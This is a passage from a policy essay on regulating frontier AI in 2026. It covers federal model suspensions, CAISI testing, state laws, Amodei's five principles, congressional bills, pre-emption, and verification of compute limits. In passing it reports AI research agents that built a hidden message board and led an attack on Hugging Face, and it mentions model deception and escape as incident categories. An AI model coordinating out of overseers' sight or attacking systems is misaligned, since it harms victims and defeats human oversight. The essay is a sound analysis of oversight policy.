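California can also penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He reads this as one document for the law and another "for real". A company may have good reasons to keep enforceable promises apart from its more ambitious plans, but the state can enforce only the compliance framework.

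### June 2026 in Washington

In June 2026 the federal government intervened in three releases or planned kinds of release without any new statute. On 2 June the White House published Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that passes the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner" receives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary, that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no public criteria for trusted partners.

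Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company under export control law to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because separating customers by nationality would have been difficult. According to RUSI, the government cited technologies essential to national security, and the two sides disagreed about a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

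OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed later in the month, and at first OpenAI released it only to a limited group of approved customers.

The security case for acting this way is reasonable. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to foreign intelligence services, and a government that learns of a serious jailbreak cannot wait months for a hearing while people exploit the jailbreak. Early access also gives agencies time to protect their own systems. Some secrecy makes sense too, since developers could train a model on published test questions, and an adversary might learn from detailed results which attacks now work.

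These reasons support keeping the questions secret, but they do not explain why the government also kept the standard secret or why it published no rule for suspending a model. Anthropic could not have known beforehand which flaw would cost it three weeks of sales. The existence of a jailbreak can hardly have been the standard, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the other developers' models stayed on sale. Anthropic was also in a wider dispute with the administration, which had banned it from Pentagon work in February. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell how much the dispute influenced the decision.

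The group Protect Democracy sued for records of the evaluation framework and received 132 pages, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus described the pages as only "very partly" revealing and wrote that almost nobody knew what the framework contained.

The June directive shows that the American government can stop a model within hours, which neither the European Commission nor any state has done. But it applied to only one company, under a rule nobody else could read. RUSI warns that developers without a common standard have to negotiate with the government one at a time, and a company already in trouble is in a weak position to refuse.

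The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would keep the test classified. Federally funded research centres, which already work with secret material and do not depend on AI developers for money, would check the standard and how the NSA applies it. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The checks would lengthen each assessment but give technical experts a chance to catch mistakes.

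#### A small federal testing centre

CAISI, a division of the Commerce Department within NIST, is the obvious body to run such tests in public. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

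Those agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot block a release. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

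Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could let politicians alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and the public still couldn't check the centre's conclusions if it had more money but didn't publish.

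The centre continues to work on tests. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised this. The benchmark gives the government its own test, with questions that developers have not seen, but no rule yet sets a consequence for a bad score.

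### What the laws leave out

#### Models that never leave the company

Most duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, but the research models that led the attack on Hugging Face were never meant for sale. In Europe, the detailed model report isn't due until a model reaches the market, so for a model used only internally, the regulator relies mainly on the company's general safety framework. The EU AI Act does cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and the duty to report incidents applies throughout a model's life. But the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a company's own AI research is a borderline case.

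California and New York explicitly cover internal use, but a quarterly summary is a slow way to follow a system that may change every day. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though deception by a model also counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May might not have met that standard, although it was the best early warning of the July attack. A law aimed at prevention would have to require developers to report some near misses.

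The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would have given the government access to developers' code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper found that the bill's penalties applied only to models released outside the company. Regulators would also have had to know which companies to investigate.

#### Evidence that only the company has

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee a company but cannot get it without oversight. An official who does not know that a message board exists cannot request its contents. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem if they were allowed to follow up on what they find, but the current ones work under contracts that the developers negotiated.

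Companies can also comply in form only. Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for risk reports could stop an unwilling developer from gaming them. Every company would complete a detailed template, but the reports would reveal most about the companies that wanted to be candid. He wants the reports independently audited, but he thinks the audits need consequences too.

#### Open weights and developers abroad

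A regulator has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. If the developer is in another country, the regulator may have no say in the release. It can forbid local companies to host or sell the model, which would keep it out of ordinary products, but a criminal can still download the weights.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and many of the strongest open models come from China. So even if a strict American rule reduced the danger from American models, the public could soon be exposed to foreign models with the same abilities.

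### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of his essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when their staff begin to use it, as well as at release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
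- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, would test models and audit developers. The authorities could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable, under a clearly defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to admit them to check how the safeguards work in practice.
- **A waiting period.** After a large jump in capability, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The regulator could extend the wait.
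- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

This outline addresses internal use better than any law in force, because it covers training and staff use as well as release. The embedded evaluators would help regulators detect a breach, and the power to block would let them act on it. The outline is weakest on clarity. It needs a number or a procedure for deciding when risk is "unacceptable", and its waiting period needs definitions of a large jump in capability and of research that improves a successor. Without those definitions, a company could describe a major model as a small update, or capability research as safety work.

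The longer wait would cover the 20 business days that Europe considers appropriate for most evaluations and leave time to repeat a failed test. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI still thinks the waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating".

On the same day, OpenAI made a rival proposal to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient at each successive threshold. It suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. At the first one, developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models. Nobody can argue about whether a developer crossed a numerical threshold, provided everyone measures perplexity on the same text in the same way. But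 even if two models predict text equally well, one could be much more dangerous than the other, depending on their later training and the tools they can use.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the competing bills by the start of December 2026. Four of the proposals would let the government stop a model. They differ most on how easily the government could do so and on what would happen to state laws.

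| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | July text bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; a November revision would keep stricter state laws |
| Senate draft (September) | The government blocks an unsafe model | Overridden |
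| Anthropic's draft (October) | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to halt the model | Overridden on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Amodei's principles (November) | The authorities block training, internal use or release | States may go further in most areas |

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft in June and introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that an emergency order could also restrict a developer's internal use of a model, which few earlier proposals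 allowed. Such an order would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would still rule out most early intervention.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft combined the power to block a model with a duty of care, which would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would let the government seek to halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to go through a federal court in Washington. Under such a law, the Commerce Secretary could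 not have suspended Fable 5 by letter. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders but make a quick response harder. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen far short of the threshold for harm.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill defines superintelligence partly by abilities that current models may already have to some degree, such as accelerating AI research and getting into secured systems without authorisation. A ban based on those abilities would need to specify very carefully which existing models it covered.

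Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces" and can veto the bill, so Democratic majorities do not guarantee that it becomes law.

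#### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or of the people who enforce them. One worry is that large AI companies want burdensome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the framework's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These thresholds would exempt start-ups, including a small laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic therefore proposes to review them every year.

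A more serious version is that weak rules would protect the large companies themselves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so AI companies could continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This argument has some force because pre-release tests are limited. But it is an argument against treating approval as proof of safety, and a regulator that can catch only the obvious dangers is still better than one with no right to examine models.

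Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Companies pay their financial auditors the same way. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may still avoid a conclusion the developer would dislike. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators or collecting the fees itself.

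Anthropic's own lobbying has made its intentions harder to judge. Its leaked draft bill caused a backlash that put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after Amodei's November essay. He praised its principles but pointed out that the company had supported only one federal bill, which contained little of what the essay recommends. Amodei has promised to make passing the legislation he recommends one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

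#### One national rule or fifty

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms, and that companies need one standard they can follow everywhere. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's economist assumed would happen, so the figure is of little use in judging frontier safety rules.

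Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes the three-year limit on state laws in the FRONTIER Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety.

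A federal floor is a compromise that would let states add stricter rules but not weaken the national ones. Amodei now supports a floor, as does Trahan's revision, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have overridden parts of California's law. A floor would make the basic rules the same for every American developer, which is what the two-developer game requires. Rules would still vary somewhat between states, and someone, probably a court, would have to decide which state laws are stricter.

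The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's objection that neither the president nor the commission has that authority. Neither measure is a statute, so the state laws may still bind developers.

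#### If China does not slow down

Opponents of binding rules often argue that such rules would hold back American companies and let China take the lead. Amodei gives this argument some weight, and he opposes a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he would protect that lead by restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

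US policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In November it restricted a loophole that let Chinese developers rent banned chips through data centres abroad, and Congress was considering tighter controls in its annual defence bill. A government worried about losing its lead can slow its rivals as well as refuse to slow its own developers. The risk of losing that lead to China is a stronger argument against long delays than against precautions that take a few weeks.

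### Rules that cross borders

China also regulates AI, though with different priorities. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the country's internet regulator. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard from 2024 recommends testing a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

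These rules are clearer than most Western ones, and the regulator can keep a service off the market. But they focus on political content, discrimination and individual rights. They also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use either. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 had few effective safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so China's licensing system doesn't seem to ensure that published weights meet the standards American laboratories set for their hosted models.

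In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to talk further about AI. The channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, because the victim's government would know whom to ask to shut them down. But each government decides what to report, and neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

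A limit would work only if each side could check that the other was keeping it, and some limits are much easier to check from abroad than others.

| Promise | What another government could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Sales and locations of chips, construction and power use of data centres | Runs divided among many small sites |
| Safeguards on released models | The public service or the downloaded weights | Special versions for selected customers |
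| Prompt reports of incidents | Traces on victims' computers | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Very little without inspectors on site | Most internal research |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect because they need so much equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips and more than nine months on 10,000. Data centres large enough for 100,000 chips are visible in satellite images, and power companies know how much electricity they use. But neither the images nor the electricity data can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

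Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to close that gap in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a record of the weights they were working on. A developer would keep enough information about its training to let an inspector repeat short segments and confirm that they produce the recorded weights. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, an inspector who repeated 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

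The scheme needs chips that their owner cannot tamper with, and a place where inspectors can repeat the training without learning trade secrets. It would also miss some of what worries developers most, because further training on an existing model can take far less computing power than the original run, and agents that do research use the same chips as agents that serve customers. Checking a waiting period would require a country to admit foreign inspectors to its leading laboratories and give them access to internal records. OpenAI has so far declined to give that much access even to evaluators it chose itself.

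Governments could begin by tracking where AI chips are. Nvidia announced in November that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to verify the location of its chips, as Lau and colleagues report. The measure is meant to enforce American export controls, but an agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs would need the same information from both countries, including the location of chips that China makes for itself.
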